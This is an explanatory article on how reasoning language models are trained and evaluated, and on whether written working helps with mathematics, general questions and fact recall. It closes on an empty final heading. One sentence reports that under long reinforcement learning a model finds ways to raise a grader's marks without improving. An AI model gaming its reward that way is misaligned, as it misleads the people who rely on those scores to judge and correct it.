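# Do reasoning language models keep their advantage in other languages and subjects?

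## What reasoning models are and how their advantage is measured

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach well known in 2024, and by late 2026 the flagship models of several leading developers work this way by default. On English mathematics and science questions, they clearly beat models that answer immediately. Their training relies heavily on mathematics, science and code, much of it in English, but their users also ask about medicine, law and local custom in many languages. It is hard to tell from published scores how much of the advantage carries over to these subjects and languages, partly because researchers use the word "gain" for several different comparisons.

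### From next-token prediction to written working

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads the question and whatever it has already written, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Each pass uses a roughly fixed amount of computation. If the reply has to open with the answer, the model has to do all the computation for that answer before it writes the first token.

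A chain of thought removes this constraint. It is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because the model was trained to write it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Without a chain of thought, the model has to produce the answer, 21, immediately. With one, it writes that 1071 is 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 is 3 × 147 + 21, then that 147 is 7 × 21. The model computes each line from the text before it, and no single line is hard. It can also check a result or abandon an approach along the way.

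A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought by default, while a non-reasoning model answers directly or with a short explanation. The reasoning model's chain of thought for one question is called the thinking trace, and special markers usually separate it from the answer. The thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens the model may use for the trace.

### Two routes of reasoning training

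Developers make a reasoning model by further training a language model with distillation, reinforcement learning, or both. The starting model already has its language abilities and its parametric knowledge, meaning the facts stored in its weights.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger teacher model. The developer collects questions, has the teacher write a reasoning trace and a solution for each, and trains the student to raise the probability of each next token in that text. The student therefore copies the teacher's prose, including how it restates a problem, tries a case, expresses doubt and starts over.

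The s1 models are a small, well-documented example that multilingual researchers have often used. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and generated the traces with Google's Gemini. They then cut the pool to 1,000. They took some questions directly from sources they trusted. From the rest, they dropped every question that either of two existing models could solve, then sampled across subjects, favoring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these 1,000 English examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. A week later they released s1.1, which used the same questions with new traces from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

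Many of these solutions were wrong. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of those in the original set and 63.0% of those in the s1.1 set. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the failures on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process. Training still raised the model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), from 84.0% to 92.6% on 500 competition problems (MATH-500), and from 49.0% to 56.6% on 198 doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). They hypothesize that the model already had the ability from earlier training and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. If so, this kind of training should add little knowledge, and the trained model probably still lacks whatever the underlying model lacked in a language or subject.

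Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no teacher's working at all. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure in detail. One training step goes like this:

1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 different answers to each, working included.
2. A program marks every answer, giving 1 if the final result matches the reference and 0 if it does not. (A further reward, for correct layout, matters less here.) Nobody marks the working.
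3. For each question, the program compares each mark with the group. The adjusted mark is A = (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's own mark, m the average of the 16 and s their standard deviation.
4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive A and lowers it for those with a negative A, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already sometimes gets right, which is a handicap in a language it handles very poorly. After 10,400 training steps, the score of DeepSeek's first model on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces had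 grown steadily longer even though length was not rewarded.

Training favours mathematics and code because it needs answers that can be marked, and a program can compare two numbers or run code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, and treats writing as harder still. A second model can mark writing, but the longer the training runs, the more the first model finds ways to raise its marks without improving. Multiple-choice questions can be checked in any subject, so the training data does include other fields. DeepSeek's set had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 15,000 logic puzzles and 22,000 science questions. Only 7.3% of the science questions fell outside physics, chemistry and biology, in areas such as health and medicine. The whole set was in Chinese or English.

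### Comparisons that pass for the same thing

The simplest experiment gives one model the same questions twice, once with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" and once without. This measures the effect of the prompt, not the effect of reasoning training. It is also flawed because a model may write out its working even when told not to, a problem researchers long overlooked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer. They either asked for the answer alone, or wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off, step-by-step prompting raised the score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over the first kind of direct answer and by 16.0 over the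 second. Of 20 published comparisons they examined, 16 had done nothing to stop the model from writing out its working. Forcing the answer can disrupt a model in other ways, so the larger figure can't be taken as the true gain, but a small gain from prompting is weak evidence that working does not help.

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from measures the effect of the extra training. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes this comparison at five sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using matched pairs that each consist of an s1.1 model and the Qwen2.5-Instruct model it came from. The difference within a pair includes everything the extra training did, so it reflects the mathematical content of that training as well as the longer reasoning. The original models also write out some of their working. On school mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter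 Qwen model averaged 413 tokens per question, compared with 1,913 for the s1 model trained from it.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, made a cleaner comparison. They had a single teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and again with it switched off, then trained one student model on each set of answers, so that only the format of the answers differed. They also point out that comparing models of equal size hides a difference in compute. Reasoning traces run 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so the same compute could often train and run a larger non-reasoning model.

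A hybrid model is a single model whose thinking a user can switch on or off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which learned both modes in joint training. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) chose hybrid models to study the recall of facts in *Thinking to Recall* because the weights and stored knowledge are the same in both modes. They also caution that a model may have had more training with thinking on, in which case its results with thinking off would understate what it could do without thinking. This comparison is becoming unavailable for the strongest systems. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models whose thinking cannot be turned off, while users can still turn it off in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 except at its highest effort settings.

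Finally, researchers vary the thinking budget of one reasoning model. Muennighoff and colleagues shorten a trace by inserting the marker that ends the thinking, and lengthen it by suppressing that marker and appending the word "Wait", after which the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. Developers of commercial models offer coarser controls. OpenAI has effort levels that run from none to max, depending on the model, and newer Claude models take an effort level instead of a fixed token budget. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) had to combine effort levels, token limits and repeated "Wait"s to cover 14 models. All of these methods test whether more thinking helps, not whether thinking helps at all. A model could get its whole benefit from the first few hundred tokens and show no further improvement with a larger budget.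 A very tight budget can also cut the reasoning off partway and exaggerate the gain from a larger one.

The weakest design compares two unrelated models. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, the 14-billion-parameter s1 model scores 55.6% on Swahili school mathematics, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 78.0% with outputs about a quarter as long. Reasoning training still seems to have helped s1 a good deal, since the Qwen model it was built from scores 40.4%. Gemma was probably just better at Swahili to begin with, so its higher score is not good evidence that long reasoning hurts in Swahili.

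### Score, advantage and gap

The reasoning advantage is a reasoning model's accuracy minus the accuracy of its matched non-reasoning model on the same questions. The English gap is one model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy on the same questions in another language. The two measures can change in ways that seem contradictory, as in the invented numbers below. Language B stands for a low-resource language, which has little training text, such as Swahili. French is a high-resource language because it has plenty.

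| Invented example | English | Language B | English gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Reasoning model | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Reasoning advantage | 10 points | 15 points | |

The advantage is larger in B, but the reasoning model still gives far worse answers in B than the non-reasoning model gives in English. The advantage is larger partly because English had only 20 points left to gain. The comparison also depends on the unit. In relative terms, accuracy rises by 12.5% in English and by 30% in B, which makes B's advantage look even larger, but the reasoning model removes 50% of the errors in English and only 30% in B. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* reports its gains for single languages in relative terms, so they look larger than they would in points.

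These figures don't show why the model scores lower in B. It may misread the question, reason badly when its thinking language (the language of the trace, which can differ from that of the question) is B, or lack the facts it needs. Knowledge coverage is the share of the facts needed to answer a set of questions that is present in the model's parametric knowledge. On a translated exam, a score of 90% in English suggests that coverage is high, but the model may still fail to recall those facts when the question is in B.

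### What a small exam can resolve

Many exams in medicine or in smaller languages have a few hundred questions, and a different few hundred would have given somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard way to estimate this variation, which treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error of a score p on n questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). If a reasoning model scores 85% and the model it is compared with scores 80%, each on 200 questions, the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 3.8 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 7.4 points, so the interval around the 5-point advantage runs from −2.4 to +12.4. The exam would need about 440 questions for the interval around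 a 5-point advantage to exclude zero.

By this standard, even the s1 results look less certain, because only the advantage on MATH-500 is larger than its margin of error (8.6 points, with a margin of 3.9). The advantage in doctoral-level science is 7.6 points with a margin of 9.8, and the advantage on the AIME, which has 30 problems, is 23.3 points with a margin of roughly 24.

When both models take the same exam, however, treating the samples as independent overstates the uncertainty, because the models tend to find the same questions hard. A paired test accounts for this by comparing their results question by question. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. In the 200-question example, independence would imply about 58 such questions, 34 in favour of the higher-scoring model and 24 against. If there are in fact 30, split 20 to 10,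 the scores are still 85% and 80%, but the margin of error shrinks to 5.3 points. With 18, split 14 to 4, it shrinks to 4.1 points, and the 5-point advantage is distinguishable from zero. A paired test requires both models' results on each question, not just their average scores.

Even a paired comparison is imprecise when the exam is very small. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on all 59,000 examples with training on their 1,000, the paired interval on the AIME ran from −13.3 to +20.0 points.

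Scores on translated exams are also less precise than they appear. The school-mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in German is likely to fail it in French. Accounting for this raised the standard error of one real score in Miller's data from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The average over all ten languages was therefore about as precise as an average over 700 unrelated questions.

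## Which English questions gain from written working

Written working helps most with English questions that involve calculation or formal logic. Researchers saw this when they prompted ordinary models to work step by step. Models with reasoning training show the same pattern, although they also gain on other kinds of question. The main explanation concerns a limit of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

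### Why writing adds computation

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text, using the output of the layer below for that token and the ones before it. The model can update all the tokens at the same time, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another in a single pass, and the limit is the same for harder questions. The model can get around this limit by writing a token. It reads that token back in at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can begin from a result that the last pass reached at the top.

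A model that answers 347 × 286 directly has to write the leading digit first. A rough estimate gives the wrong digit, since 350 × 290 is 101,500 and the true product is 99,242. To get the 9, the model needs to do nearly the full calculation, including carries, in one pass. With written working, it can calculate 347 × 200 = 69,400, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082 one at a time, then add the first two to get 97,160 and add the third to get 99,242.

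Naming the capital of Australia involves no such intermediate results, so written working gives the model no partial answer to build on. Whether it answers correctly depends on how strongly its weights link Australia to Canberra. Thinking might still help a model recall a fact in some other way, but the limit on depth gives no reason to expect it.

Theorists have made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input, and the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. In the standard mathematical model, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied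 how much written steps add for a question of n tokens. They showed that about log n steps (ten or so for a thousand tokens) add little, and they could not find a concrete problem that so few steps would help with. With n steps, the transformer can do whatever a finite automaton can, such as following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time, the class P. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that when a model's arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, T written steps are enough to carry out any circuit of T gates.

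The claim that written steps add power assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists the question as open. A bigger difficulty in applying these theorems is that they concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may never find that setting. Multiplication, for example, lies inside TC⁰, so in theory a transformer can multiply long numbers in one pass, but a particular model may not have learned to do it.

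Li and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic examples to test the theory. One task, addition with a fixed modulus (as on a clock face), suits parallel computation. The other three probably require serial steps: composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On those three, models that answered directly either needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

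A more recent test gives only weak evidence against this. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the last item was true. Most models scored near 100%, and seven of the 16 were non-reasoning models with room for only a short reply. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% by giving that answer every time, without following 128 steps in one pass. In another part of the benchmark, a premise contradicted an item in the middle of a five-link chain, and the correct answer was "Indeterminate". The non-reasoning models scored about zero on these questions, while the reasoning models got some right but were unreliable. This fits the idea that working helps when a shortcut fails, although the two groups are not matched pairs, and the models were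 not told to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict.

### What prompting studies had found by 2024

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) provide the best summary of the evidence from before reasoning models became common. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons between them. The average gain from step-by-step prompting was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9, compared with a rise from 56.1 to 56.8 on everything else. Sprague and colleagues did not count this smaller rise as a success, because the step-by-step answers used more computation. They argued that a fair test would give the direct method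 the same amount, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts.

Some of the exceptions turned out to be mostly calculation. One task from BIG-bench Hard is nominally about navigation, but the model mostly has to count steps. Other exceptions were harder to explain this way, such as a set of school science questions and a private dataset for rating dialogues.

They then ran their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 41.6 on the competition problems in MATH. It made little or no difference on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension, including passages from the US law school admission test. The gain therefore depends more on whether someone could turn the question into an expression and compute the answer than on whether the question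 takes thought in the everyday sense.

The clearest illustration comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and found that up to 95% of the total gain from written working came from the questions with the sign. This is a crude way to find mathematical questions, since a question can count as mathematical just because the model calculated something in its response. Still, the result explains how a broad exam can show an overall gain while most of its subjects show almost none.

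Written working also helped with some non-mathematical questions. Among 182 pairings of a model with a dataset of knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant improvement, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 26 of these. Another ten came from StrategyQA, whose questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, require the model to break the problem into parts. Six came from MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries. Like mathematical problems, the questions in StrategyQA and MuSR have intermediate results, though these aren't normally written as equations.

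To find out which part of the working helps, Sprague and colleagues separated making a plan from carrying it out. For a word problem, the model first wrote a short Python program to set up the calculation. It then either stated the answer straight away, worked through the program step by step, or handed it to a Python interpreter. Having the plan accounted for only part of the gain on many of the datasets, and working through it raised the scores most. The interpreter did better still in most cases. This roughly fits the serial-computation account, since the written steps do a job that a conventional computer does more reliably.

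These findings all concern prompting, mostly of models that had not been trained to think at length. They also rest on the assumption that the direct answers contained no working, which Ariel and colleagues showed many studies failed to ensure. Sprague and colleagues did check that the answer came early in the output in their own experiments, so the problem probably affects the studies they collected from the literature more than their new results.

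### The effect of reasoning training at equal size

Reasoning training might have made written working useful for more than arithmetic, since a model that has learned to check itself and start again could apply those habits to other questions. The best test is a controlled experiment by Boizard and colleagues, who trained student models on a teacher model's answers. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, answered 1.3 million general-purpose prompts both with thinking on and with it off, and the students' training data differed only in that setting. The students were Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three other models judged only the final answers, so the length of the working earned no credit.

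The main comparison uses 12 of the 18 benchmarks, three in each of four groups. The table shows the reasoning advantage in points for each group and model size (B means billion parameters), along with the actual scores for the largest model.

| Questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Scores at 14B, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 | 66.1, 74.2 |
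| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 | 82.3, 90.4 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 | 53.6, 74.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 | 76.2, 90.9 |

At 14B, reasoning training still gives a larger advantage in mathematics than on general questions, but its advantage on general questions is far more than the 0.7 points that step-by-step prompting gave outside mathematics, symbols and logic. Training seems to help with ordinary questions more than prompting did. The effect sizes are hard to compare, though, because the benchmarks and models differ and Boizard and colleagues trained their student models from base models.

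The general open-ended gains also need careful interpretation. Two of the three benchmarks, SQuAD and CoQA, supply a passage that contains the answer, and the third, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as a word limit. None requires recall of an obscure fact. The baseline may also have been weak. Non-reasoning students trained only on mathematics scored higher on these questions than those trained on the general data (70.8% against 66.1% at 14B). Against that stronger baseline, the reasoning advantage would be 3.4 points instead of 8.1.

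Model size matters most on general multiple-choice questions, where reasoning training hurt the smallest model and made no real difference at 1.5B. One possible reason is that small models reason so badly that they miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Boizard and colleagues read some of the traces and found that smaller models often followed dead ends or restated the problem without making progress. At every size, traces that led to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that led to right ones, so a long trace often means that the model is stuck. They tried cutting off traces that exceeded a certain length, but this reduced accuracy as well as computation and brought no net benefit.

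They also found that the student model got most of the gain even when the first three-quarters of its training data were ordinary answers and only the last quarter was reasoning traces. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' view that reasoning training largely activates an ability the model already has, although the last quarter still contained about 325,000 examples, far more than their 1,000.

### The same comparison at equal compute

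The same compute could instead go to a larger non-reasoning model, so Boizard and colleagues also plotted accuracy against compute. They looked for the models on the frontier, meaning those that no other model beats in accuracy with the same compute or less.

The non-reasoning models needed much less training compute to reach similar accuracy. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B non-reasoning student was about as accurate as a 3B reasoning student with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the 7B non-reasoning student roughly matched a 1.5B reasoning student that took 1.6 times as much compute to train. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

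The compute needed to answer questions depended heavily on their format. On open-ended questions, reasoning models wrote outputs about 7 times as long as those of non-reasoning models that used similar compute, but they were accurate enough to approach or reach the frontier. On multiple-choice questions, the ratio rose to between 10 and 15, and reasoning models fell well behind the frontier at most sizes. They could still be more accurate on these questions, but a larger model would have achieved the same gain with less compute.

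Boizard and colleagues are inconsistent about models of 7B and above. In one passage they write that no reasoning student matched a non-reasoning one with the same training compute at any size they tested. In another, they write that reasoning models from 7B upward reach the frontier on open-ended questions, for both training and running compute. The case for reasoning at those sizes is therefore stronger on the compute needed to run a model than on the compute needed to train it.

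Boizard and colleagues conclude that format predicts the value of reasoning and that subject does not. Sprague and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that subject matters a great deal and answer format "not much". The two papers seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Sprague and colleagues asked how many more questions a model gets right when it writes out its working. By that measure, subject matters in Boizard and colleagues' own table too. Their 14B model gained 8.1 points on general questions in both formats, compared with 21.1 and 14.7 points in mathematics. Their claim about format is about whether the gain is worth the extra computation. A non-reasoning model can answer a multiple-choice question very briefly, so a long trace increases the computation by a larger factor than in the other format, and a larger model can often pick the right option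 without one.

Neither side has especially strong evidence on format. Sprague and colleagues relied on two datasets that were not multiple-choice. Step-by-step prompting brought no overall improvement on the one that required combining facts from several documents, and a mild improvement on the one where the model planned a longer response before writing it. Boizard and colleagues tried to hold the subject constant by comparing one open-ended and one multiple-choice benchmark in each of law, programming and physics. Reasoning again helped more on the open-ended benchmarks. But summarising C code and answering exam questions about computer science are different tasks as well as different formats, and the legal pair has the same problem. A cleaner experiment would use identical questions in both formats.

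### When the options help with the answer

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks to find out whether models do well on multiple-choice exams by solving the problems or by using information in the options. A model might substitute each option into an equation until one fits, or rule out the options that look wrong. This is a reasonable way to take a test, but chatbot users rarely supply candidate answers. By one count that Raman and colleagues cite, only 7.2% of real user requests resemble multiple-choice questions.

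The study compared several versions of the same question. In one, the model saw the question without options and wrote its own answer. In another, it saw the options from the start and could reason about them. A third gave the options but no question. Another version, used only with non-reasoning models, had the model work on the question alone, then see the options and immediately choose one. This version couldn't be used with reasoning models because they always think before answering, so they would reason again after seeing the options.

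Simply subtracting the open-ended score from the multiple-choice score would exaggerate the effect, because a model can guess. If a question has k options, a model that knows the answer to a fraction F of the questions and guesses on the rest should score F + (1 − F)/k. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as whatever the model scores above that. In their notation this is

E = (M − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k,

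where M is the multiple-choice accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right without options. With four options, guessing should bring it to 70%. If it actually scores 80%, E is 10 points, and those points depend on seeing the options.

When models could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered open questions. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did considerably better with options than without. This was true even when the researchers matched each open-ended answer to the closest option, so strict marking of those answers is less likely to explain the difference. The models that gained included the reasoning models, which can always reason about the options in the ordinary exam format.

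To make elimination less reliable, Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option is correct. With four options, this statement replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. The change reduced the benefit of seeing the options and narrowed the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The more common remedy, replacing easy wrong answers with harder ones, did not reliably help and sometimes led models to exploit the options more.

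Part of the reasoning advantage on a multiple-choice exam can therefore come from handling the options well. This may explain some of the 8.1 points that Boizard and colleagues' largest model gained on general multiple-choice questions, since they did not test the same questions without options. It would not explain the 21.1 points the model gained on open-ended mathematics, where there were no options.

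## Whether thinking helps a model recall facts

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question, such as what the capital of Australia is, gives it nothing to work out in steps. When a model seems not to know a fact, its weights may contain nothing about it, something false in its place, or the fact itself in a form that the question fails to bring out, much as people sometimes cannot produce a name they would recognize at once. Experiments from 2026 show that even the strongest models have many facts they cannot produce directly, and that thinking often brings out facts the weights contain. The common claim that a model cannot reason its way to a fact it does not know is close to true when the fact is missing from the weights.

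### When the fact is missing

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, contains a proof of the claim for what they call arbitrary facts. These are facts that nobody could work out from anything else, such as a particular person's birthday. Let A be the correct answer, p the trained model, T everything the model writes while it thinks, and R its final answer. The model has no source of information about A except its weights, so whatever R reveals about A must have passed from p through T, and it can only shrink on the way. For a given question,

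I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; p),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the question has m equally likely answers, Fano's inequality turns this into a floor on errors:

probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; p) + 1) / log₂ m.

A birthday has 365 possible answers, so specifying one takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365). If the weights hold no information about a person's birthday, the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. This bound is loose, since a random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. If the weights held 4 bits of information about the birthday, the bound on the minimum error rate would drop to 41%.

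The proof does not cover facts that follow from other facts. For example, one of Zhao and colleagues' test questions is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that has never seen these facts together can still recall that Picasso died in 1973 and then look for an album from that year. The proof also does not show how much of the information in its weights a model can use when it answers without thinking. If much of that information goes unused, thinking could recover some of it.

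### Facts that a model holds but cannot produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to count such facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club". To check whether a model had stored a fact, they turned thinking off and gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before the answer. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. If it was right in more than half of its attempts at either task, they counted the fact as stored. Next, they took the passage away and asked four questions, two in each direction (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at the Boardwalk). They counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

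By these definitions, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. With thinking on, the share they could not recall fell to 11–12%. Among models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. That difference is the best evidence that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts and seldom helps them derive facts. In the few cases where a model recovered a fact that had failed the storage test, it could have inferred the fact, made an educated guess, or stored the fact without the test detecting it.

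Thinking helped Gemini 3 Pro recall rare facts more than popular ones. The model had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Models also had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of the source text, but not when they could choose the answer from four options.

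The definitions widen the gap between the number of facts counted as stored and the number counted as known. A passage of about a hundred words gives strong hints, so the storage test may credit a model with some facts it only guesses, while a fact counts as unknown if the model fails even one of four questions. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in training. Even so, Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. For local customs or specialist medicine, even large models may store a much smaller share of the facts.

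Testing a model without thinking underestimates its knowledge coverage, because facts the model has stored but cannot recall without thinking are counted as missing. The storage test cannot distinguish a missing fact from a false one stored in its place, because the model completes the passage wrongly in both cases.

### Switching thinking on

Gekhman and colleagues studied how thinking changes the range of answers a model can reach. They tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains hard, realistic questions with short answers. EntityQuestions contains questions built from templates, and the team used four templates with many possible answers: who wrote a work, whom a person married, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician.

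They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They drew n = 100 answers to each question in each mode. If c of the 100 are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question with 2 right answers in 100, this gives 2% at one attempt, 19% at ten and 75% at fifty. If thinking only made likely answers likelier, it would raise pass@1 and make little difference at large k. A gain at large k means that thinking brings out answers the model almost never gives without it. Some of that gain can be luck, because a model that names a different plausible year each time will eventually hit the right one.

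Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k grew. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues also found that weaker models benefited more, although they measured the benefit in relative terms, which favours models with low starting scores.

The labels supplied with SimpleQA-Verified mark 903 of its 1,000 questions as single-step. Thinking helped about as much on these as on the questions marked as needing several steps or reasoning, so multi-step questions do not explain the result. The second group is small, though, and the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

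Models can write out their reasoning even with thinking switched off, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that they do so more on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones. If the models did so here, the benefit of thinking would look smaller than it is.

### Thinking without content

A trace that contains no derivation might still help by letting the model compute more before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then having the model answer. Scored on a single attempt, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler, and its accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

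The team also ran a version with the sentence written only once, to rule out an effect of extra training in thinking mode. The full-length filler consistently did better than the single sentence, so length itself helped.

The filler text cannot record intermediate results the way written steps in arithmetic can, because the researchers chose its words in advance. It only adds positions where the model's layers can compute in parallel before the answer begins. These extra positions seem to be enough to improve recall, though nobody has shown what the model computes at them.

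On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, but performance declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. When the model was allowed many attempts, filler of any length did worse than real thinking, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain from thinking to what the reasoning traces contain. But with a single attempt, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions in a later experiment on nearly the same questions, so empty filler had already produced most of the gain that a user would see.

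### Recalled facts as stepping stones

In its traces on these questions, the model rarely deduced anything. It mostly listed candidate answers, planned searches it could not carry out, or mentioned related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts helped the model reach the answer, an effect they call factual priming. They had a second model extract the facts from each trace and delete any that only repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the one the first model had settled on. They then switched thinking off and gave the first model the question and the remaining facts.

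Giving the model the list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. A meaningless text of the same length did much worse, which rules out length as the main cause. The facts still beat the meaningless text, though by less, after the team deleted every fact that mentioned the answer at all. The model did better still when the team put the list in place of the trace and left thinking on. On EntityQuestions, this matched full thinking with far fewer tokens.

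One of their examples is a question about who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given that list without the statement naming the tenth king. When given filler text instead, it named the seventh king. The list does more here than prompt related ideas, because a model that has written down the ninth king only needs to recall who came next. So some recall does involve intermediate results, even when the question looks like a single step.

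### Invented facts and lost answers

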